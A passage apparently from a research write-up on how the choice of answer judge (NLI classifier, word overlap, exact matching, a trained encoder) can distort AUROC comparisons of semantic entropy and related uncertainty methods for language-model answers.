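The useless method now appears to be clearly better than the useful one.

Using one judge for both grouping and marking causes this problem when the same weakness affects both on the same questions. Lamb and colleagues compared word overlap with marking by mutual entailment between the response and a short reference. Such marking would carry this risk if the same classifier also grouped long answers. The risk is smaller when all the answers are short. It is also smaller when marking requires only that the response entail the reference, as in one of the methods used by Kaur and colleagues, because extra detail in the response then does less harm.

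Using different judges does not always solve the problem, because they can share a bias. A word-overlap score can mark a long correct answer as wrong, so it may share a length bias with an NLI classifier. Santilli and colleagues found that prompted language models had the least length bias of the marking methods they tested, which makes them a better choice when answer lengths vary.

The trained encoder raises a subtler version of the same concern. It learned which answers to merge from Qwen's marks on the training answers, and its AUROC depends on Llama's marks on the test answers. If both models accept vague answers, the encoder may learn to merge vague answers with precise ones, and doing so would raise its AUROC. This seems unlikely to account for a gain of 0.26 on TriviaQA, where most answers are simple facts. Having people mark a sample of the test answers would show whether it does.

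The choice of which answer to mark can also reverse a ranking of methods, even if every mark is correct. In *Anchor and Check*, when each method was scored on its own final answer, semantic entropy over one sample from each of two models had an AUROC of 0.842, against 0.819 for a check that compares one temperature-0 answer from each. When both methods were scored on whether the target model's temperature-0 answer was right, semantic entropy fell to 0.785 and the check stayed at 0.819, although the groups were the same.

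### Changing the judge for convenience

Researchers who compare many methods have a practical reason to choose a faster judge. With 20 answers per question, the NLI classifier in the encoder experiment took about 1.2 seconds per question, while the trained encoder took 0.03 seconds. Exact matching is faster still, and *Anchor and Check* uses it for all its main results, including those labelled semantic entropy.

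Exact matching did no apparent harm on the two short-answer datasets, since the NLI model gave lower scores there. With unconstrained answers, exact matching would put nearly every response in its own group and make semantic entropy look useless. Researchers who replace the judge in a benchmark should therefore compare the replacement with the original on a sample of the benchmark's answers before treating the result as evidence about the published method.
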